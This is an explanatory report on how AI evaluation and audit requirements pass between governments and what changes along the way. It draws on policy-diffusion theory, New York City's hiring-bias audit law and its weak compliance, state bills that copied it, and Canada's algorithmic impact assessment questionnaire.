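# How AI evaluation and audit requirements spread between governments, and what is lost on the way

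## How governments borrow rules, and what an AI evaluation requirement contains

Many governments now require companies and public bodies to test, assess or audit the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build or use. An *evaluation requirement* is a rule of this kind, or an official expectation that falls short of a rule. Few governments write these requirements entirely from scratch. Officials borrow thresholds, audit formulas, questionnaires and even whole institutions from other governments, and the result often differs from the original.

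The pattern is older than AI. In the United States, regulatory agencies with economists on their staff write impact assessments, which estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, and a unit of the White House budget office checks them. European governments later adopted the tool and kept its name, but changed how it worked. Radaelli reported in *How Context Matters* (2004) that in Denmark, where the state and organised interests settle much policy by bargaining, officials used the assessment as another bargaining tool. In some countries the assessment lost its closing comparison of costs with benefits, which left the parties with partial estimates to bargain over.

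### Why one government follows another

Policy diffusion occurs when other governments' earlier choices influence a government's own choice of policy. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, contrasted this idea with the assumption in most comparative research that each government decides alone, based on its own economy, parties and institutions. They sorted the possible influences into four mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion.

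A government is learning when it adopts or changes a rule because of evidence about how the rule worked elsewhere. Simmons and colleagues describe the ideal case with Bayes' rule. Officials start with several hypotheses about what a policy does and give each some weight. When results arrive from abroad, each hypothesis's new weight should be proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of those results if the hypothesis were true. Consistent results from several countries shift officials' beliefs and make them more certain, but not necessarily correct. Nobody can collect all the evidence, so officials tend to look at neighbours or famous successes, and they can become very confident in a wrong lesson.

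Emulation means adopting a rule because respected or similar governments have it, regardless of its results. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) compares learning to a child avoiding a hot burner after watching somebody touch it, and emulation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

In competition, a government adopts, weakens or delays a rule to attract or keep business against rival jurisdictions. The pressure comes from peers that sell the same goods or seek the same investors, and it works only if the rule affects fairly quickly where money goes. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, applied this idea to AI. Governments must weigh regulatory arbitrage (companies moving to wherever the rules suit them) against fragmentation (a different rulebook in every country), and the likely result is some harmonisation within clubs of countries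 with similar interests. The evidence is historical analogy from privacy, competition policy, intellectual property and cloud computing, so this is better read as a forecast than as a finding.

Coercion is pressure from a stronger government or body, through funding, market access, trade terms or overriding law. It can also be softer, as when a large economy moves first and changes the situation so much that smaller ones have little choice but to follow. The "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because firms apply them worldwide or other governments copy them, is a borderline case of coercion.

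In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell had offered a similar classification to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. Leaving market competition aside, they named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from bodies an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy peers that seem successful when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions whose members train in the same places and carry the same idea of good practice from job to job. Mimetic and normative pressure both count as emulation in the fourfold scheme. Regulators of AI are seldom sure what a good test looks like, so mimetic copying is an obvious possible explanation for the borrowing described below.

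### Antismoking laws in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden tried to tell the four mechanisms apart in practice by studying local smoking laws. They followed the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000, and recorded when each passed its first law of three kinds between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. ("City" is shorthand here for the mayors, managers and councillors who decide.) Each city contributes one observation per year for each kind of law until it adopts that kind. There are more than 30,000 observations, and about 1.5 per cent of them are adoptions.

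A regression model then estimated how the odds of adoption changed with a measure of each mechanism, controlling for factors such as the city's income and education and the state's smoking rate. The competition measure is the total population of cities within ten miles that lack the law, divided by the city's own population. If a town lies next to a city five times its size and neither restricts smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2, because the town has far more diners to lose.

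| Mechanism | What changes | Odds of adoption, mechanism on its own | Odds of adoption, all four in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Ten more percentage points of the state's people live under local laws of this kind | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | The competition measure rises by one standard deviation | −33% | −26% |
| Emulation | The nearest bigger city already has the law | tripled | +58% |
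| Coercion | The state has passed its own law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | The state forbids or limits local laws | −94% | −94% |

The last column is calculated from the coefficients Shipan and Volden published for the joint model. The emulation row changes most. When emulation was tested alone, having a bigger neighbour with the law seemed to triple a city's odds of adopting it. Adding the other mechanisms to the model cut the coefficient by more than half, mainly because much of what had looked like copying was learning from cities across the state, including the bigger neighbour.

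The mechanisms also differ in how long their effects last. When Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value from two years earlier, the emulation effect fell by nearly half and became barely distinguishable from zero, while the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter. This fits the idea that imitators act quickly or lose interest, while evidence about a law and the threat from a rival without one persist.

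City size also mattered. A bigger neighbour's law raised the odds of adoption by 59 per cent for a city of 50,000 and by 34 per cent for a city of 500,000, but had no effect at about 1.2 million people. Fear of losing business stopped mattering at a much smaller size, around 147,000 people for two adjoining cities of equal size. Larger cities also learned more from others. Only coercion showed no reliable difference between large and small cities. If the same holds between countries, small governments with few specialists should be the most likely to copy an AI rule without studying it, though the smoking data cannot establish that.

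Three features of the study limit what we can learn from it about AI. First, the coercion it examined mostly consisted of states stopping cities from adopting rules, whereas in other settings coercion makes governments adopt them. The tobacco industry pressed for such state laws as a strategy. When North Carolina gave localities three months to act before its ban on new local rules took effect, they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

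Shipan and Volden's learning measure captures only the opportunity to learn. They had no figures on how well each city's law worked, so they counted the people living under such laws. They argue that this is reasonable because antismoking laws were known to work and cities rarely repealed them, and they concede that without such evidence it would be harder to say what anyone had learned. That evidence does not exist yet for most AI audits.

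The study's most important limit here is that its data record only whether a law exists, not what it requires. An outright ban on smoking in government buildings and a rule that sets aside a few rooms for smokers count as the same event. The study can therefore explain why a kind of law spread, but it can't show how much of the original remained in the copy.

### Signs that point to each mechanism

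Researchers cannot run a regression on a single AI law, so they rely mostly on its drafts, hearings, dates and wording, and on letters from companies.

Copied wording is the easiest sign to find. It shows that the drafters had the earlier text, or a source both texts share, but does not by itself show why they used it. How they handled the earlier text's mistakes is more informative. A copy that repeats a definition everyone in the first jurisdiction has found unworkable suggests emulation, since anyone who had looked at the results would have changed it. A copy that repairs the definition, or closes a loophole that companies had used, suggests learning, as does a hearing at which officials discuss how many firms complied. Simmons and colleagues base the general test on success. If governments are learning, measurable good results in one country should make adoption elsewhere more likely.

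Evidence of competition lies in when a government acts relative to its rivals. Signs would include a legislature that waits until a neighbour's rule is in force, or that softens its bill soon after a rival has softened one, and ministers who talk about companies leaving. Simmons and colleagues warn that openness to world trade is not enough evidence by itself, though many studies have relied on it. The researcher has to name the rivals and connect one government's move to theirs.

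A claim of coercion needs an identifiable actor that wanted the rule, a means of pressure (a grant, a loan, access to a market, a superior law), and an adopter that depended on what the actor controlled. Even then, calling the adoption coerced can be misleading. Some governments accept loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because they want the conditions imposed on them, according to research that Simmons and colleagues cite. Benson and Jordan noted in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* (2011) that it is debatable whether EU member states are victims of rules that their own ministers first had to approve.

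Emulation is the hardest to detect, because researchers tend to infer it only after other explanations have failed. The better signs are that a government adopts a rule quickly, justifies it by who else has it rather than by what it achieved, or plainly lacks the means to carry it out. Shared language, religion or expert networks can also be evidence, if they still predict adoption after allowing for trade, pressure and the rule's results.

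A single adoption can show several of these signs at once. When a neighbouring city bans smoking in restaurants, it supplies evidence, stops competing for smoking diners and sets an example. The IMF's advice comes with both money and the prestige of its economists. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang of cuts in public employment among rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments acted on evidence that cuts had helped an economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors had. They were learning, but a fashionable economic doctrine determined which lessons they noticed. It therefore makes more sense to ask how strong the evidence is for each mechanism than to attribute every law to just one.

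### When similar laws prove nothing

All of this assumes that diffusion took place, and it may not have. Governments may adopt similar rules independently because they face the same problem. Max Weber pointed out that people who put up their umbrellas at the same moment are usually responding to the rain. When a chatbot reaches users in fifty countries in the same week, fifty ministries may each begin drafting rules. Simmons and colleagues make the same point about changes in world prices, which affect every government and might lead each to respond in the same way without considering what the others do.

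Shared advisers create a subtler version of the problem. The same academics, campaigners and company lobbyists speak to many legislatures, and they may explain much of the similarity between laws on the most capable AI models. The order of events helps show whether one government influenced another. An expert who works on one government's law and then takes it to a second government is a channel of diffusion, because the second government is receiving the first one's choice. If both governments receive the expert's report at the same time, their laws may match closely even though neither influenced the other.

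Resemblance can be a weak guide to whether governments copied each other. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 17 public registers of the AI systems that governments use, checking each for 23 possible fields of information. For each pair, they computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. If governments were copying recent registers, those launched within two years of each other should be more alike than those launched further apart. Das and Guha randomly shuffled the launch dates to see how large a difference chance would produce, and found no convergence over time. They also found no clear clusters by region.

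Even if they had found similarities between registers, these would have revealed little about how the registers spread. They point out that registers can look alike because administrators face similar problems, because the same norms circulate everywhere, or because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system. Identifying a mechanism requires evidence of a relationship between adopters: a borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network, or officials' own account of their design decisions. Several well-known claims about the spread of AI rules do not meet this demanding standard.

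### What happens to a rule on the way

The study of policy transfer, a neighbouring field, follows particular policies from exporter to importer and pays more attention to what arrives. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) distinguishes three ways a transfer can go wrong. It is *uninformed* when the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its original country, *incomplete* when the borrower leaves out an element that made the original succeed, and *inappropriate* when the borrower ignores economic, political or social differences between the two places. In the case of an audit rule, an uninformed borrower might not know that companies in the first country had largely ignored it. An incomplete copy might require the audit but omit the agency that reads the reports. A transfer would be inappropriate if the rule depended on private lawsuits for enforcement and the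 new country's courts rarely heard them.

Borrowers also change rules on purpose. Everett Rogers's standard textbook on how innovations spread uses the neutral term *reinvention* for changes that users make to an innovation as they adopt it. Researchers who study policy transfer have tried to grade how far such changes go. Benson and Jordan reproduce one scale that runs from photocopying through copying, adaptation, hybrid and synthesis to "disciplined inspiration" and selective imitation. At the loosest end of the scale, almost any knowledge of a foreign policy could count as transfer, which Benson and Jordan recognise as a weakness of the concept.

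A government can also copy a rule's text intact while practice stays the same. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures apart from daily work so that the work can go on as before. This is called *decoupling*. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, which many countries ratified. Welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. The others may have signed in good faith, but they lacked the money. Decoupling is also a risk when a government is coerced into adopting a rule, because entrenched interests can quietly resist it. Evaluation requirements are especially prone to decoupling, because an audit done only on paper satisfies the rule and hides the fact that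 nothing else has changed.

Impact assessment, which Denmark repurposed for bargaining, had nearly all of these problems in Europe. By 2004 every EU member state had committed to some form of it, but Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain had not gone beyond pilot projects. Radaelli traced the differences to who did the work and for whom. The American version relied on specialised agencies full of economists, who naturally used efficiency as their measure. In Europe a ministry usually wrote the assessment, and its civil servants, often generalists or lawyers by training, tended to treat it as a procedure to complete correctly. Italy introduced the tool under pressure from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, through a few advisers and one keen minister. Business, civil society and academics took no interest, and the effort lost momentum. By Dolowitz and Marsh's definitions this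 looks both incomplete and inappropriate, because Europe adopted the American document without the economists or an audience that would challenge its numbers.

*Diffusion without convergence* (Radaelli, 2005), the published version of this research, concluded that ideas travel more easily than the content of policy tools. European governments had adopted the same "bottle", in Radaelli's image, and filled it with different "wines". Some assessments existed only on paper, and others were basic counts of administrative burden under a grander name.

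An EU-funded project on administrative and regulatory innovations, covering 38 countries from 1968 to 2006, found little sign that later adopters studied earlier ones. The project summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, reports scant evidence that adopting countries communicated on the basis of what they had learned. It also names early adoption as a major predictor of how fully a country implemented the policy. Early adopters may have wanted the tool for its own sake, while latecomers wanted to be seen to have it, or early adopters may simply have had more time to implement it.

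### The seven parts of a requirement

Two countries that both "require AI audits" may require different things. An audit requirement has seven parts: the trigger, the object, the method, the pass mark, the assessor, the disclosure and the consequence. An invented example shows what each part does. Country A has a rule for software that ranks patients in emergency departments by urgency, and Country B has borrowed it.

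| Part | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what brings a system under the rule | Any software that ranks emergency patients | Only software that ranks them without a nurse's confirmation |
| Object: what the assessor tests | The system as each hospital has installed it | The vendor's standard product |
| Method: how the test works | Comparison with senior doctors' judgements on 1,000 past cases | "Appropriate testing" |
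| Pass mark: what counts as good enough | The software misses at most 2% of patients who needed immediate care | None |
| Assessor: who does the testing | A laboratory approved by the health ministry | The vendor |
| Disclosure: who sees the result | Anyone, on a public website | The ministry, in summary, if it asks |
| Consequence: what follows from failure | The hospital switches the software off until it passes | A fine for not supplying the summary |

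A minister in Country B can truthfully say that the country, like its neighbour, has a testing rule for this software, and a yes-or-no count of laws would record two adoptions. The table also shows that the parts depend on one another. Without a pass mark, no result counts as a failure, so penalties can apply only to missing paperwork. The narrower trigger lets hospitals avoid the rule by having a nurse click "confirm". A test of the standard product cannot detect a fault that appears only with one hospital's patients or settings.

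Each of the eight cases that follow, from hiring audits in New York City to pass marks for chatbots in China, compares the original requirement with its copy on the same seven parts. Whether a difference is a loss depends on what the part did in the first country and whether something else does that job in the second.

Suppose that Country B has three hospitals and no laboratory able to run the test. Accepting certificates from Country A's laboratories would change the assessor but do patients little harm, provided the hospitals in the two countries are alike. If nurses in Country B really examine every ranking, the narrower trigger may direct scarce effort to where the danger is. The missing website could also be harmless in a country where hospitals already publish every inspection report they receive. A copied rule can also improve on the original. Country A's 1,000 past cases might include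 very few children, and officials in Country B might read the published results and demand a separate score for them.

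## Hiring-bias audits: from New York City to state bills

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its central formula comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978 to tell employers when a test or other hiring method would count as discriminatory. Legislators in several states later proposed audits like the city's, but the formula had already lost most of its legal force when the city adopted it from the federal guidelines.

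### A rough screen from 1978

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer hires 20 per cent of the men who apply and 12 per cent of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate, which lawyers call the four-fifths rule. The guidelines were still in the 2024 edition of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) regulations.

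A ratio of 0.60 does not by itself establish adverse impact. If 25 men and 25 women apply and the employer hires five men and three women, the gap is two people and could easily be due to chance. The guidelines let officials discount such a result, or look at a longer period or at the same procedure's record elsewhere. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the employer hires 200 men and 120 women, the ratio is the same, but chance would almost never produce it. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying.

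An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally justify it with a validity study. The study might show that test scores correlate with later job performance, or that the test is a fair sample of the work. It must include a search for other procedures that would serve the employer about as well and exclude fewer people from the disadvantaged group. Employers must also keep records. If an employer has not done so and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact. These requirements are based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it.

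The four-fifths formula is easy to separate from these provisions. Raghavan and Kim observe in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* that many computer scientists and practitioners who try to make models fair cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. A program can compute the ratio instantly, while a validity study requires evidence about people doing the job.

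### What the city kept

Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the city's bill in early 2020, and the council passed it in late 2021. The law left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which consulted on two drafts before publishing its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The department described its calculations in the notice as consistent with the section of the federal guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule, but it did not adopt that rule.

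| Part | Federal guidelines, 1978 | Local Law 144 and its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any procedure an employer uses to select people | Software whose output decides alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules human conclusions |
| Object | The whole selection process for a job, then usually its components if the whole has an adverse impact | One tool, sometimes with data from several employers |
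| Method | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, read with statistical significance and sample size in mind; a validity study if there is adverse impact | Selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two |
| Pass mark | 0.80, as a rough screen | None |
| Assessor | The employer, whose records officials can inspect | An independent auditor |
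| Disclosure | Records available for inspection | A summary on the employer's website |
| Consequence | Agencies treat the procedure as discriminatory unless the employer justifies it | Fines of $500 to $1,500 for a missing audit or notice; nothing for a bad result |

The city improved in some respects on the federal guidelines, which did not require employers to publish anything, bring in an outsider, or report separate figures for groups such as Black women. A tool could disadvantage Black women even if its results for women and for Black applicants as a whole looked acceptable.

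Leaving out the pass mark is also defensible, since 0.80 was only ever a screen and a rigid threshold would have misrepresented it. But the city also dropped the further inquiry that a low ratio leads to under the federal guidelines. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's answers to frequent questions, explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows. Other discrimination laws still apply, and complaints under them go to a different city agency. One of the department's own example audits, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the federal guidelines, that ratio would prompt questions about sample size, as the example includes only 12 Asian women, and then perhaps about whether "culture fit" predicts good work. Under the city's rules, the employer only has to post the ratio and can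 keep using the tool. Because the audit doesn't test whether scores predict good work, a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well.

Statistical significance was also left out. In the department's other model audit, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. By a standard test for comparing two proportions, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 1978 text would allow officials to treat it as adverse impact if it also mattered in practice. A reader who remembers the four-fifths rule will still take 0.84 as a pass.

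The narrow trigger matters even more, because under the city's definition two employers can use identical software and only one needs an audit if the other gives the score slightly less weight, or says that it does. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, this was an incomplete transfer. It also looks more like emulation than learning, because the department justified its calculations as consistent with a respected federal text, without citing any results that text had achieved.

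### Pooled data, small groups and medians

The city normally requires "historical data", meaning records from actual use of the tool, and auditors may combine records from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or if it has never used the tool before. The pool can include employers that were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

Suppose that two employers use the same tool and pool their data:

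| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 250 of 500 | 225 of 500 | 0.90 |

Employer A selects women at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.50, but it is allowed to post a ratio of 0.90 because it contributed its records. Readers cannot work out Employer A's own ratio from the summary.

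Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. For example, one employer might select 80 per cent of both its 400 male and its 100 female applicants, while another selects 20 per cent of both its 100 male and its 400 female applicants. Each treats the sexes alike, but the pooled selection rates are 68 per cent for men and 32 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.47.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Audits on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed likely to contain results from the same analyses.

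An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. A single selection can change the ratio of such a small group considerably. In the department's first model audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But this is the only ratio below 0.80 among the fourteen combinations of sex and race in the table, and the auditor could have omitted it because these women are well under 2 per cent of the applicants. The summary would still have to give the group's number of applicants, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion, so a determined reader could work out the missing ratio. The guidelines handled the same problem by using more data from a longer period, which is slower but may produce a usable result for small groups.

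For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the audit measures what share of each group scores above the median of the whole sample, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. In a January 2023 comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the audit firm Holistic AI warned that the metric could also mislead when scores cluster around two separate values, but the department kept the median in the final rule.

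### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the documents the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers. Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit report, and only 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, the figures were 14 and 12. The sample leans towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

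These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be waiting for an auditor. It might also have kept its audit private, sent notices by email, or posted both on a page that the students could not find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

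Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, and a likely explanation is that employers with worse results didn't publish them. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under federal law. If it posts nothing, it risks a city fine, and only if somebody notices. The researchers calculated that the fine would be at most $547,500 a year. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

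Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024, after sending 42 invitations. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the results. Interviewees also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the federal four-fifths rule. In nine interviews, auditors described the rule as a flawed target that they had to address anyway because their clients wanted to know about it. The rule therefore still influenced employers, by giving them a reason not to publish their audits. The sample is small and some auditors refused to take part, but auditors have little apparent reason to invent stories that make their own product look ineffective.

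Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger collection of 44 reports from July 2023 to November 2024, containing 116 separate audits. They found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80, whereas the first study found that 2.3 per cent of individual ratios were that low. An audit can contain more than twenty ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53 per cent. If 2.3 per cent of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 38 per cent of audits with twenty ratios would contain at least one. The rest of the difference may come from the later period or the wider search.

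Their more serious finding concerns applicants who did not state their race or sex. These were missing from the calculations in 83 per cent of audits, and in several they greatly outnumbered the applicants whom the auditor could count. The city forbids auditors to guess the missing information. Gerchick and colleagues therefore worked out how far each ratio could move. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

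*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

The lower figure is what the ratio would be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper figure is what it would be if the tool selected them all. In the department's first model audit, which had 250 unknown applicants, the ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. Among the real audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70 per cent of ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still too high for a reader to take a published ratio of 0.85 at face value.

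Some audits barely measured anything. The city permits invented or otherwise non-historical "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16 per cent of reports used it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

### The state audits the city

Auditors for the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. They checked 32 companies that the department had also reviewed. The department had found one problem and the auditors found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy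 of the department's compliance reviews.

"Possible" is an important qualification because, as Wright and colleagues noted, an outsider can rarely tell whether a tool falls within the definition. Even so, the gap between one and 17 means that the department's lack of findings was not evidence that employers were complying. The department relied on complaints, and applicants rejected by a tool rarely know that they have anything to complain about.

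The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI expects stricter enforcement, but it performs bias audits for employers and would benefit from that. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

### The original loses its backing

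Meanwhile, on June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the federal government's own guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations, and the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

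Employers can still lose a case over unintended discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. But if federal agencies stop bringing such cases, an employer risks less by posting a low ratio on its website, and it is less likely that anyone will act on it. The city's audit relied on other laws to give its results consequences, and one of the most important of those laws is now weaker.

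The city's rule also defines its racial and ethnic categories by reference, as those that employers must report to the EEOC on the EEO-1 form. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to abolish that form. If it does, the impact-ratio formula would remain, since the city wrote it out in full, but on a literal reading there would be no required categories to apply it to. The department could fix this with a short amendment.

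### The state bills

Legislators in New Jersey, New York State and Pennsylvania, among others, proposed audits of hiring software while New York City was still preparing its own. Two of the bills, New Jersey's Assembly Bill 4909 (December 2022) and New York State's Assembly Bill 567 (January 2023), show how differently states could copy the city.

| | Local Law 144 | New Jersey A4909 | New York State A567 |
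|---|---|---|---|
| Who must arrange the audit | The employer, every year | The vendor, before selling the tool and every year afterwards | The employer, every year |
| What it measures | Impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Predicted compliance with the state's discrimination law | Disparate impact on protected groups |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The buyer of the tool | The public, in summary, and the state labour department |

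New Jersey's bill closely follows the wording of the New York City bill of early 2020, not the law that the council eventually passed. The 2020 draft barred vendors from selling unaudited tools and required them to include a yearly audit in the price. Groves and colleagues explain that the city later moved the audit duty to employers mainly because it has little power over software companies based elsewhere. A state has more power over what companies sell within its borders, so the older draft may have suited New Jersey better. Vendors also hold the data and the model, which employers' auditors often could not obtain. But the New Jersey bill would not have made audit results public, and it had no formula for making audits comparable.

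The New York State bill stayed closer to the city's law, but it would have had employers file their summaries with the labour department, giving the state a central collection. The city has none, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for reports that employers had scattered across their websites or overwritten with new ones.

Neither bill passed. New Jersey's expired when the legislative session ended in January 2024, and New York's expired at the end of that year. Sponsors in New Jersey tried again, but by the end of 2025 no state had enacted a version of the city's audit. In April 2026 RiskTemplate still described other states as watching the city's model. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it relied on companies' own impact assessments instead of outside audits.

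The city's poor results probably do not explain why the first state bills failed. Both bills were introduced before the city began enforcement in July 2023. The first systematic evidence on compliance did not appear until 2024, when New Jersey's bill had failed or was about to, so neither the drafters nor the colleagues who left the bills in committee through 2023 could have learned from it. Legislators in later sessions could more plausibly have done so, since anyone who asked about New York would have heard that few employers had posted anything. But if they had studied that experience, at least some would probably have brought back a repaired bill, with a wider trigger or a consequence for bad results, and cited the city's numbers in its defence.

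The other explanation is that industry stopped the state bills modeled on the city's law. Businesses did try to influence that law. The comments on the second draft of its rules include submissions from the software company Workday, the law firm Gibson Dunn and the main association of human-resources managers. The hospital system NYU Langone, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year, asked the city to consider exempting health care. It objected to waiting ten working days after notifying applicants before it could use its software. Groves and colleagues' account of the narrowed definition shows that such pressure could succeed. But in New York City it weakened a law that still passed, which is only indirect evidence about what happened in the New Jersey and New York State legislatures, and most state bills fail even when nobody works to stop them.

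Industry opposition is still the better supported of the two explanations, because the same companies had the same reasons to object in every state and had already shown that they could change a bill's text. Proving it would require committee records or lobbying disclosures that tie particular objections to the stalled bills. The case for emulation at the drafting stage is stronger, because New Jersey's legislators copied a text that its drafters had already abandoned, and did so before anyone had run an audit under the law that replaced it.

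## Impact questionnaires and public registers for government algorithms

New York City wrote its audit law for employers. Governments also use algorithms, for example to sort visa applications or benefit claims, and some have set rules for their own departments (the comparison of twenty jurisdictions, below, counts them). One approach is a questionnaire that officials complete before a system goes into use, and another is a public register of the government's systems. Canada has both, and a department's score on the questionnaire determines what it must do next.

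### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), before they start using a system, and to publish the result. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration, issued the directive. The Treasury Board Secretariat, staffed by civil servants, maintains the questionnaire.

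About 97 institutions fall under the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer has the final say and the software only summarises the file. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can avoid the audit by giving a tool's score a little less weight. Canada's directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems, or systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly.

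The current version of the questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes as of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, who the clients are, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: capabilities, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
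| Decision: the kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data: personal information, security classification, quality | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

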